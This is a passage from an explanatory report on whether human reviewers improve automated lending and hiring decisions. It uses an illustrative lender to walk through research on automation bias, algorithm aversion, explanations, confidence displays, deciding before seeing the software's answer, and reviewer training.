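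A gap of two points could also be luck. Only the 92 decisions that reviewers changed can affect the gap, so the usual check divides the difference between the numbers of spoiled and corrected decisions by the square root of their sum: (52 − 40)/√92 ≈ 1.25. Statisticians normally want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. With 2,400 cases and the same proportions, the value would be 2.5. If the software and the reviewers score about the same alone, Larkfield should also use half the cases to decide which is better and the other half for the comparison. Otherwise it will tend to pick whichever was luckier, and the score to beat will be too high.

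### When the right answer is unknown

For loans, the difficulty is in knowing the right decision at all, since Larkfield never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

When a reviewer approves an applicant the software would have refused, the repayments eventually show whether she was right. But when she refuses an applicant the software would have approved, there are no repayments to check, so a test that used only past loans would leave out every sound applicant she turned away.

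The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom the software would have approved and reviewers refused. Suppose Larkfield breaks even on small loans when 12 per cent of borrowers default, and it grants 100 loans to these applicants. If eight default, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent, so Larkfield can't tell whether such loans are profitable. If 32 out of 400 default, the range narrows to about 5.5 to 11 per cent, and Larkfield can conclude that its reviewers are turning away profitable customers. It should leave out applicants who clearly can't afford the loan, because a default hurts the borrower as well.

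If cases go to reviewers at random, Larkfield can also compare a lenient reviewer with a strict one. If each handles 1,000 applications, the strict reviewer might approve 600, of which 30 default, and the lenient one 700, of which 39 default. The extra 100 loans then produce nine extra defaults, and that 9 per cent rate is low enough for the loans to be worth making. This assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one does, which is only roughly true in practice.

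Other remedies are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. A credit agency may have records of whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, but those loans had different terms, and the records don't show how applicants refused by every lender would have repaid. Experienced reviewers can also judge the full file without seeing the software's answer, as in the previous section. This measures how often the reviewers being tested agree with experts, who may share their blind spots.

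### The average result

Vaccaro and her co-authors searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so they converted every result into Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results and corrects slightly for small samples.

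People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with a small effect size of 0.23.

The loss came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. The combination fell 0.27 short in those tasks but was 0.19 ahead when people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. The researchers suspect that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked one. If they are right, Larkfield is more likely to benefit from a reviewer who edits a drafted letter than from one who second-guesses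 a score.

It mattered even more who was better alone. Where people were, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over both. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout and the same pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these:

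| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits the data, and if it is right, firms that buy software because it outperforms their staff may find that the same staff are poor at checking it.

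In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to review. However, the participants were often crowdworkers or students, and the tasks were the ones researchers had chosen to study. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any particular firm.

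### Does newer AI change the result?

Those experiments used older technology, and few of them involved generative AI. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI, extract the numbers and update the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The pattern is the same as before, and the shortfall is, if anything, larger. It shrinks to 0.20 without the experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers.

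Only 54 of the 451 experiments behind these figures measured the AI by itself. Without that measurement, researchers can tell whether AI helped people but not whether the people were needed. The 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways.

The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review is slow, many of the experiments will have used models that firms have already replaced. Its numbers also depend on AI agents having read the papers correctly. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on a different company's model rechecked another 30. It found no wrong figures, but it disagreed with 17 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, in cases where it couldn't open the full text. Vaccaro and colleagues call these checks a sanity check and want larger independent ones. I am less worried because the result agrees with the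 one they got by hand in 2024.

### Managers and recruiters

Laboratory participants have little at stake and often little expertise, so evidence from people who hire for a living is more useful here. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a test and let managers overrule its recommendation. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations. The researchers measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed.

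Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who hired against the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. This comparison avoids part of the missing-outcome problem because it requires outcomes only for the people each manager hired, not for the rejected applicants. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test lacks. Some overrides may still have been good. A manager might also have cared about something other than length of stay, such as how an applicant treats customers, and the measure would then count a sensible choice as a bad one. The test was a conventional job test rather than modern AI, but the managers were in the same position as Larkfield's reviewers.

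In a second study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from data on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answer for everyone, including those the recruiters rejected. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others got a "good" AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75 per cent, or one that was almost always right, and he told them in the instructions which one they had. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the last 32 counted.

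| Help | Machine's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| "Bad" AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| "Good" AI | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% |

The study is famous for the claim that better AI made recruiters worse because they stopped paying attention, but the evidence is mixed. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the good AI spent no longer, while those with the bad AI spent about ten seconds more. But the one-point difference in accuracy between the good-AI and bad-AI groups could easily be chance. The gap is clearer only on a second measure, which gives more credit for correct decisions made confidently, and even that gap is at the edge of statistical significance. The management professor Ethan Mollick wrote in a popular account that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with no AI,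 but this doesn't match the study's table.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same numbers differently. Recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted everything the good AI recommended, so their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. On this reading, they relied on the AI too little. Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The instructions described the good AI as performing "very well" and the bad one as performing "well", and differed in other small ways, so it is unclear whether recruiters were responding to the AI's accuracy or to the wording.

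Collins is right about this task. The recruiters had no relevant information that the AI lacked, and those using the near-perfect AI still overruled it often enough to lose about 15 points. On the job, recruiters can call a referee or ask a candidate to solve a problem. The experiment didn't allow this, so it can't show how much that would help. The algorithms, which software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, also predate today's AI.

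### Fair and biased recommendations

A reviewer should reduce discrimination as well as improve accuracy. The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight does prevent it. The full report is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The main figures are also in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

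The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. In the other, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers therefore knew how each "applicant" had performed before anyone chose between them. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

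A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't change how often people followed the advice. Without AI, people somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's own summary, describes the fair AI's effect more cautiously, as a reduction in gender bias rather than an end to it. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. People's own preferences influenced their choices as much with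 either AI as without one.

Reviewers let some of the AI's bias through and added some of their own. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had, but on average they earned no more with AI than without it.

The experiment is artificial, since real lenders use more than six facts and a grade. The AI was also a small conventional model that is now several years old. In follow-up interviews, participants found the set-up relevant to their work but questioned the choice of facts. They also said that they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A lender that expects its reviewers to stop discrimination should therefore tell them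 what to look for and compare outcomes for each group with and without review.

### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policy documents and argues that requiring human reviewers could do harm if they often fail. He finds that most evidence shows that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output and at knowing when to override it. Policies that rely on reviewers anyway make a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt a system it would never have trusted without reviewers. Green wrote about government, but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

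Green's best example is a criminal case in Wisconsin. The state's supreme court had doubts about software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but allowed judges to use it because they kept their discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to affect sentences, and if it is, the court's doubts about its quality still apply.

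He also describes how organisations change their account of an algorithm to suit the audience. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. A lender could similarly tell investors that its model outperforms people and tell the regulator that people check the model. When something goes wrong, as Wagner also warned, the employee gets the blame, although managers chose the system.

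Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start. He doesn't want them to remove people and let the algorithms run. The requirement for public approval doesn't carry over to a private lender, but the requirement for evidence does, so Larkfield should run the three-way test before it cites its reviewers as a safeguard.

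One of three good replies is that reviewers may have information the machine lacks. HIIG, the institute behind the German lending study, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases, and the couple with the severance payment show why. But the managers who overruled the job test presumably also thought they had extra information, so a firm should check whether its reviewers' extra knowledge leads to better results.

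Another reply is that averages can hide rare but very costly errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few of these. Suppose that in 1,000 loans the software makes 100 ordinary errors costing €600 each and two that cost €30,000 each, for instance by lending to a fraud ring. The total is €120,000. Reviewers raise the number of ordinary errors to 120 but prevent one of the €30,000 errors. Including €12 for each review, the total falls to €114,000, although more decisions are wrong. A test on 600 cases would contain only about one €30,000 error, so it couldn't show whether reviewers catch them. A firm that relies on this argument has to plant known examples of such errors among the real cases and check whether reviewers catch them.

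The third reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. The law may give the customer a right to one, somebody should be answerable for the result, and people may accept a decision more readily if a human made it. These reasons still apply when a test shows that reviewers make decisions worse, but a firm that keeps its reviewers for such reasons should know how many extra wrong decisions it is accepting. In Larkfield's test, there were 12 extra wrong decisions in every 600.

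I think Green's argument is right about firms that point to a reviewer instead of fixing the software, but too pessimistic in general. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the bird experiment shows that people and software together can do much better than either alone.

### When to expect a gain

The best-supported predictor of whether a reviewer will improve decisions is whether people are better than the machine at that kind of case. It also helps, as Meyer argued, if the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

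Dividing the work may also help. In the 2024 study, only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. At Larkfield, software could work out what an applicant can afford while a reviewer finds out whether her new job is permanent.

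The evidence for adding explanations to the screen is weaker. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results. In the 2026 results, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that they help a reviewer outperform the machine.

All of this suggests looking for particular kinds of case where review helps, rather than asking whether it helps overall. Larkfield's 600 applications came from 450 salaried and 150 self-employed borrowers:

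| Borrowers | Software alone | Reviewers alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 91% | 80% | 84% |
| Self-employed | 70% | 80% | 84% |

Reviewers worsened the decisions on salaried borrowers and greatly improved those on self-employed borrowers. If the software decided alone for salaried borrowers and reviewers used it for self-employed borrowers, Larkfield would get 537 of the 600 decisions right, or 89.5 per cent, better than any single arrangement in the original test. Any refusals the software made alone would need the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

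For the self-employed, the four-point advantage of showing reviewers the recommendation comes from only six cases, so Larkfield can't yet tell whether the reviewers need to see it. Larkfield should also repeat the whole comparison on new applications before changing anything, because anyone who compares enough groups will find one where the reviewers did well by luck.

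## Helping staff rely on the system when it is right

In Larkfield's 600-case test, reviewers overturned 52 of the software's correct decisions and let 44 of its errors through. If managers told them to trust the software more, they would probably spoil fewer correct decisions but miss more errors. If managers told them to be more sceptical, the opposite would happen. Larkfield needs appropriate reliance, which means following the software when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Reviewers' trust therefore has to match the software's reliability, and more trust is an improvement only where they have too little. (Larkfield's figures are again illustrative.)

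### Trust is not the same as reliance

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. Ashoori and Weisz (2019) report in *In AI We Trust?* that experiments on trust in machines use this definition most often. Reliance means following the system's output, and it doesn't always match trust. A reviewer with 40 files left at four o'clock may follow a score she distrusts, and a colleague who praises the software may still check every figure.

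What people say about a system poorly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they took its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

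People can also follow advice that they rate poorly. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French regulator CNIL, describes an experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. The more expert doctors gave lower ratings to the advice labelled as AI, but good or bad advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it had. Larkfield therefore can't use a staff survey to find out whether its reviewers rely on the software too much.

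Trust still influences whether people use a system at all, so it helps to know what trust is based on. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed three grounds for trusting another person: ability, benevolence and integrity. Software has no intentions or principles, so Lee and See described corresponding grounds for machines.

| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | A question for Larkfield's reviewers |
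|---|---|---|
| Ability: can they do this? | Performance: what does it do, and how reliably? | How often is it right about self-employed borrowers? |
| Integrity: do they keep to principles I accept? | Process: does its method suit the situation? | Can it handle income that arrives once a year? |
| Benevolence: do they mean well towards me? | Purpose: what did its designers build it to do? | Does it predict default, or hardship for the borrower? |

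A system can do well on one of these grounds and badly on another. A model that predicts default accurately may be no help in judging whether a borrower will have to skip meals to repay.

A firm can also raise trust without improving the system. Ashoori and Weisz asked 320 people to rate written scenarios, such as an AI model that determines a prison sentence. Trust ratings rose when the scenario said that people could examine the model's reasoning, or promised information about its training and testing. Participants never saw that information, so the promise of it raised their trust in a model that might have been bad. Trust can also depend on colleagues. In interviews for *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), AI practitioners and people affected by AI decisions said that other people influenced their trust more than the system's features did.

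Lee and See wanted trust to follow differences in a system's capability, a property they called resolution. Larkfield's software was right for 91 per cent of salaried borrowers and 70 per cent of self-employed ones. A reviewer who expects it to be right 86 per cent of the time for both groups has the correct average, but she will tend to question it too often about salaried borrowers and too rarely about self-employed ones.

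### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure reliance, a firm can have a reviewer decide each case by herself, then show her the software's answer and let her change her mind. Suppose one of Larkfield's reviewers does this for 300 past applications with known answers. She and the software agree from the start on 235 of them. The other 65 show how she handles disagreement:

| Before she sees the software's answer | Cases | What she does next |
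|---|---|---|
| She is wrong and the software is right | 50 | Switches to the right answer in 40 (80%) |
| She is right and the software is wrong | 15 | Keeps her right answer in 6 (40%) |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the 80 per cent figure "relative AI reliance" and the 40 per cent figure "relative self-reliance". Ten of the experiments use these measures, which researchers introduced in 2023.

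The reviewer readily accepts good advice but is poor at resisting bad advice. When she disagrees with the software, she gives way in 80 per cent of the cases where it is right and holds firm in 40 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. Someone who gave way at random three times out of four would score 75 and 25 per cent on the same measures, so she can tell right advice from wrong only a little better than chance.

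She ends up right in 46 of the 65 disagreements. If she had always accepted the software's answer, she would have been right in 50. Telling her to be more sceptical wouldn't necessarily help. The software is right in most of these disagreements, so if she accepted its answers less often without getting better at recognising its errors, she would lose more right answers than she saved. To do better than always accepting its answer, while still accepting 80 per cent of the good advice, she would have to keep at least 11 of her 15 right answers.

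Many experiments use a simpler measure that would hide the problem. They count every final decision that matches correct advice as good reliance, even if the person had already reached the same answer. Suppose she and the software were both right in 220 of the 235 cases where they agreed. On this measure, she follows correct advice 96 per cent of the time, mostly because she had already reached the right answer herself.

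The two rates leave out the 15 cases where she and the software were both wrong. The detection rate includes them, so it is only 20 per cent, or 6 of the software's 30 errors. Trusting the software more or less would not fix these cases, because neither she nor the software had the right answer at the start. She would need new information, such as from a call to the applicant. Larkfield should also be careful with the 40 per cent figure, because it is based on only 15 cases, and her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent.

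### Rejecting a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than a person's. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports a series of experiments. In several, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. Only some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and the actual results. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's future predictions or on a human's.

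In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of the people who hadn't seen the model at work bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. People turned away from the model even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors explain this by showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Choosing the human over the model meant accepting errors up to twice as large, according to Barot.

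Letting people adjust a model's output reduces their aversion to using it. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), the same researchers had people predict students' scores on a standardised test. In one experiment, just under half chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with around 70 per cent when they could adjust each prediction slightly. The share was about the same whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

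Larkfield could use this approach for its forecast of next month's applications, which managers might otherwise replace with their own guesses. It shouldn't use the approach for refusals that are supposed to have meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft requires a reviewer with authority to change the decision, and permission to move a score by two points may not be enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

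### Accepting a wrong answer

Other experiments found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. Participants all then received the same advice and could revise their estimates, but some believed the advice came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. On average, the first group moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice and the second group moved 30 per cent.

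Giving more weight to an algorithm is sensible if the algorithm is good, but it becomes automation bias when people stop checking. A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong this bias can be among professionals. They had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

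| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the gap.

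These results conflict less than their names suggest. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose the algorithm if they hadn't seen it make mistakes, and Logg's participants hadn't seen any mistakes either. The radiologists had seen only correct suggestions, and nobody told them when a later one was wrong. People seem fairly willing to follow a machine at first and to turn against it once they see its errors. Logg and her co-authors also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was participants' own estimates instead of someone else's. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

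Larkfield's threshold sends reviewers the approvals most likely to be wrong. About a quarter of these are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of all approvals. A reviewer who judges the software by her own queue will therefore think it much worse than it is overall. Her impression is right for the cases she handles, so it would be a mistake to correct it by telling her that the software is 97 per cent accurate. But the impression becomes misleading when she moves to another task, such as rechecking a random sample of routine approvals.

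### Fluent errors

Language models make automation bias harder to avoid because their wrong answers read like their right ones. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this with seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting answer to some puzzles and the correct answer to others.

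Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 32 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. They were also more confident than people without one, although about half of its answers were wrong. The 80 per cent figure covers only puzzles on which people chose to ask for help, so they may have had little idea of the answer themselves.

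A chatbot can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent when no money was at stake. In another experiment, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

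The researchers picked the questions to make the AI fail, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work. They do show a risk for Larkfield, where "I don't know" is often a reviewer's most useful conclusion because it makes her call the applicant. If a generated summary of the bank statements fills every gap with a plausible sentence, she may not realize she should call.

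### Feedback and track records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a direct test of whether people learn how reliable a language model is. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the third experiment, researchers instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer about which the student had been very confident. The table shows how many students it talked out of that answer:

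| Adviser's first four answers | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't learn to distrust an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one but followed both equally.

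Feedback made students wary of the bad adviser, but it may also have made them more likely to be misled by the good one, since 67 per cent accepted its only error. People can learn from a good track record how often a system is right, but not how to recognise when it is wrong. A reviewer who gets accurate feedback on software that is right 97 per cent of the time may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of effort.

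Shaw and Nave got a better result when they combined feedback with a small payment for each correct answer. People rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20 per cent, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The puzzles suited this approach because anyone who made the effort could work out the answer. In the film experiments, where people couldn't check the answer, payments and penalties helped much less, raising the share of correct answers only from 7 to 14 per cent when the AI's answers appeared automatically.

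The main obstacle in lending is that feedback comes too late, if it comes at all. A borrower may default two years after the reviewer approved the loan. Larkfield can give each reviewer 20 past cases a month that experienced colleagues have already decided, and tell her the answer immediately. At ten minutes each, this takes about 3 per cent of her casework time. The set should contain more software errors than her normal work, so that she practises recognising them. Larkfield should also show results separately for salaried and self-employed borrowers, because a single average would hide where the software is weak.

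Reviewers may resent the exercise if they see it as a test of whether they deserve their jobs, and Dietvorst's results suggest that some will reject the software after seeing its errors. Showing them their own error rate next to the software's is fair, but it may not persuade them, since Dietvorst's participants rejected the model even after seeing it perform better.

### Confidence figures

Showing the system's confidence takes almost no time, but it seems to do little to improve the final decision. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people predicted from census data whether somebody had a high income. Those who saw the model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as intended. But their decisions didn't become more accurate, because people who know that the model is unsure still don't know the right answer.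 Raees and Papangelis include displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

The display is even less useful when the software has already applied a threshold to the same figure to choose the cases for review. Everything in the reviewer's queue is then doubtful, and she learns little from seeing a 24 per cent chance of error on one file and 26 per cent on the next. Language models' stated confidence is also often too high on hard questions. Larkfield could give the reviewer something to check by telling her which input is uncertain, for instance that the software couldn't classify a large payment in March.

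### Explanations

Explanations are probably the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and an explanation. An expert panel had determined the right choices. Overall, clinicians were not significantly more accurate with the recommendations than without them. They did significantly worse than when deciding alone if a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

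*Explain To Decide* (2023) found that explanations of a system's advice affected how often people switched to correct advice, but had no significant effect on how often they kept their own right answer. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples of similar cases switched to correct advice more often than those given explanations that listed the important factors, but resisted wrong advice less often than those given no explanation. Both effects are uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 per cent or less to 25 per cent or more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

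So explanations seem mainly to make people agree with the software more, which can still improve the results if the software is usually right. Suppose explanations led the reviewer with the 80 and 40 per cent scores to accept 44 of the 50 correct recommendations instead of 40, but to keep only 4 of her own 15 right answers instead of 6. She would get two more decisions right overall but be a worse check on the software. If Larkfield wants more agreement, letting the software decide is cheaper, as long as Larkfield observes the legal safeguards.

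*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help if they let a person verify the answer. A reviewer who is told only that the software marked an applicant down for "unstable income" can judge only whether that sounds plausible. If the software highlights the three months in which no salary arrived, she can check the bank statement and notice that the applicant was on parental leave. In generated summaries, each claim should link to the line in the document that supports it. A fluent paragraph of reasons is a poor substitute because, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes, people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic.

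Reviewers may not read even a good explanation when they already agree with the result. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. At Larkfield, a reviewer who was going to refuse an applicant anyway might approve a letter that gives a false reason for the refusal. If each explanation takes a minute to read, the five reviewers will handle about 16 fewer cases a day.

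### Deciding first

A firm can make reviewers record their own decision before the software shows its answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick agreement and makes people think. Raees and Papangelis count it among the few measures that improve appropriate reliance.

The best-known evidence is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. About 200 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing ingredients, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the recommendation, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately, but they still followed a good deal of it. People tended to like the most effective designs least. The designs also mainly helped people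 who enjoy mental effort, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least.

Deciding before seeing the system's answer protects reviewers less when the system can argue. The students in Jones's experiments had all answered before they met the adviser, and it still talked many of them out of correct answers they had been sure of. Some students got a one-line hint with the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. On the last question, the hint changed 17 per cent of answers and the conversation changed 42 per cent. This suggests that Larkfield's software should show its recommendation and the relevant documents but not debate the case with the reviewer. However, the adviser was always wrong on that question, so the comparison doesn't show whether students would have ignored a correct hint just as readily.

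If deciding first adds two minutes to a ten-minute review, Larkfield's team will handle 150 cases a day instead of 180. Larkfield could reduce the lost time by using the method only for large loans and a random quarter of the rest. This would irritate reviewers less, and their first answers would give Larkfield the data it needs to calculate the two reliance rates.

### Training

General familiarity with AI isn't enough to help staff tell good advice from bad. Barot reports that in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning were less likely to follow the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

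Training that teaches people about their own mistakes has more promise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own ability at a logic task relied too little on an AI system. A short tutorial that showed them where they had gone wrong improved both their self-assessment and their reliance, but it risked making reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. Larkfield should therefore check how often each reviewer rejects good advice and how often she accepts bad advice before deciding what to teach her.

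Practice should also include failures. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, much as a supplier's demonstration would, and this may have taught the radiologists to expect the rest to be correct too. In a 2008 experiment using a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees see the automated aid give a wrong diagnosis, and only warned the others that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, although this didn't fully protect them from following a wrong diagnosis later.

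A three-hour session for Larkfield's five reviewers would take as much time as about 90 reviews. The best material would be real files that the software got wrong, such as one for a restaurant that recovered after the pandemic, or one with a severance payment that the software treated as the end of an income. Reviewers would practise finding the document that reveals the mistake. Larkfield would need to repeat the session whenever the supplier changed the model.

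## Earning the trust of the people decided about

Larkfield's reviewers can learn how reliable the software is by practising on old cases with known answers. Applicants can't. Most of them meet the software once and see neither the model nor its track record, so they judge it by how Larkfield treats them. A customer whose payment a bank blocks is in the same position, and so is an employee whose bonus depends on a ranking. Their trust also has a practical use, since an applicant who thinks nobody will listen won't bother to report that her data are wrong. (All of Larkfield's figures in this section are illustrative.)

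### What makes a procedure seem fair

Procedural fairness concerns how somebody reached a decision, not whether the result was good. The applicant should be able to give her side to someone who can act on it, which a form without a free-text field prevents. She should also get reasons for the decision, and Larkfield should apply the same rules to her as to everyone else. Software is good at this consistency because it gives identical applications the same score, whereas two reviewers may disagree. There also has to be a way to correct mistakes.

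The chance to correct a mistake may matter more to people than knowing that a human was involved. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people saw a procedure as fairer if they could contest the decision. The same study found no evidence that human oversight made it seem fairer.

### Does adding a person raise trust?

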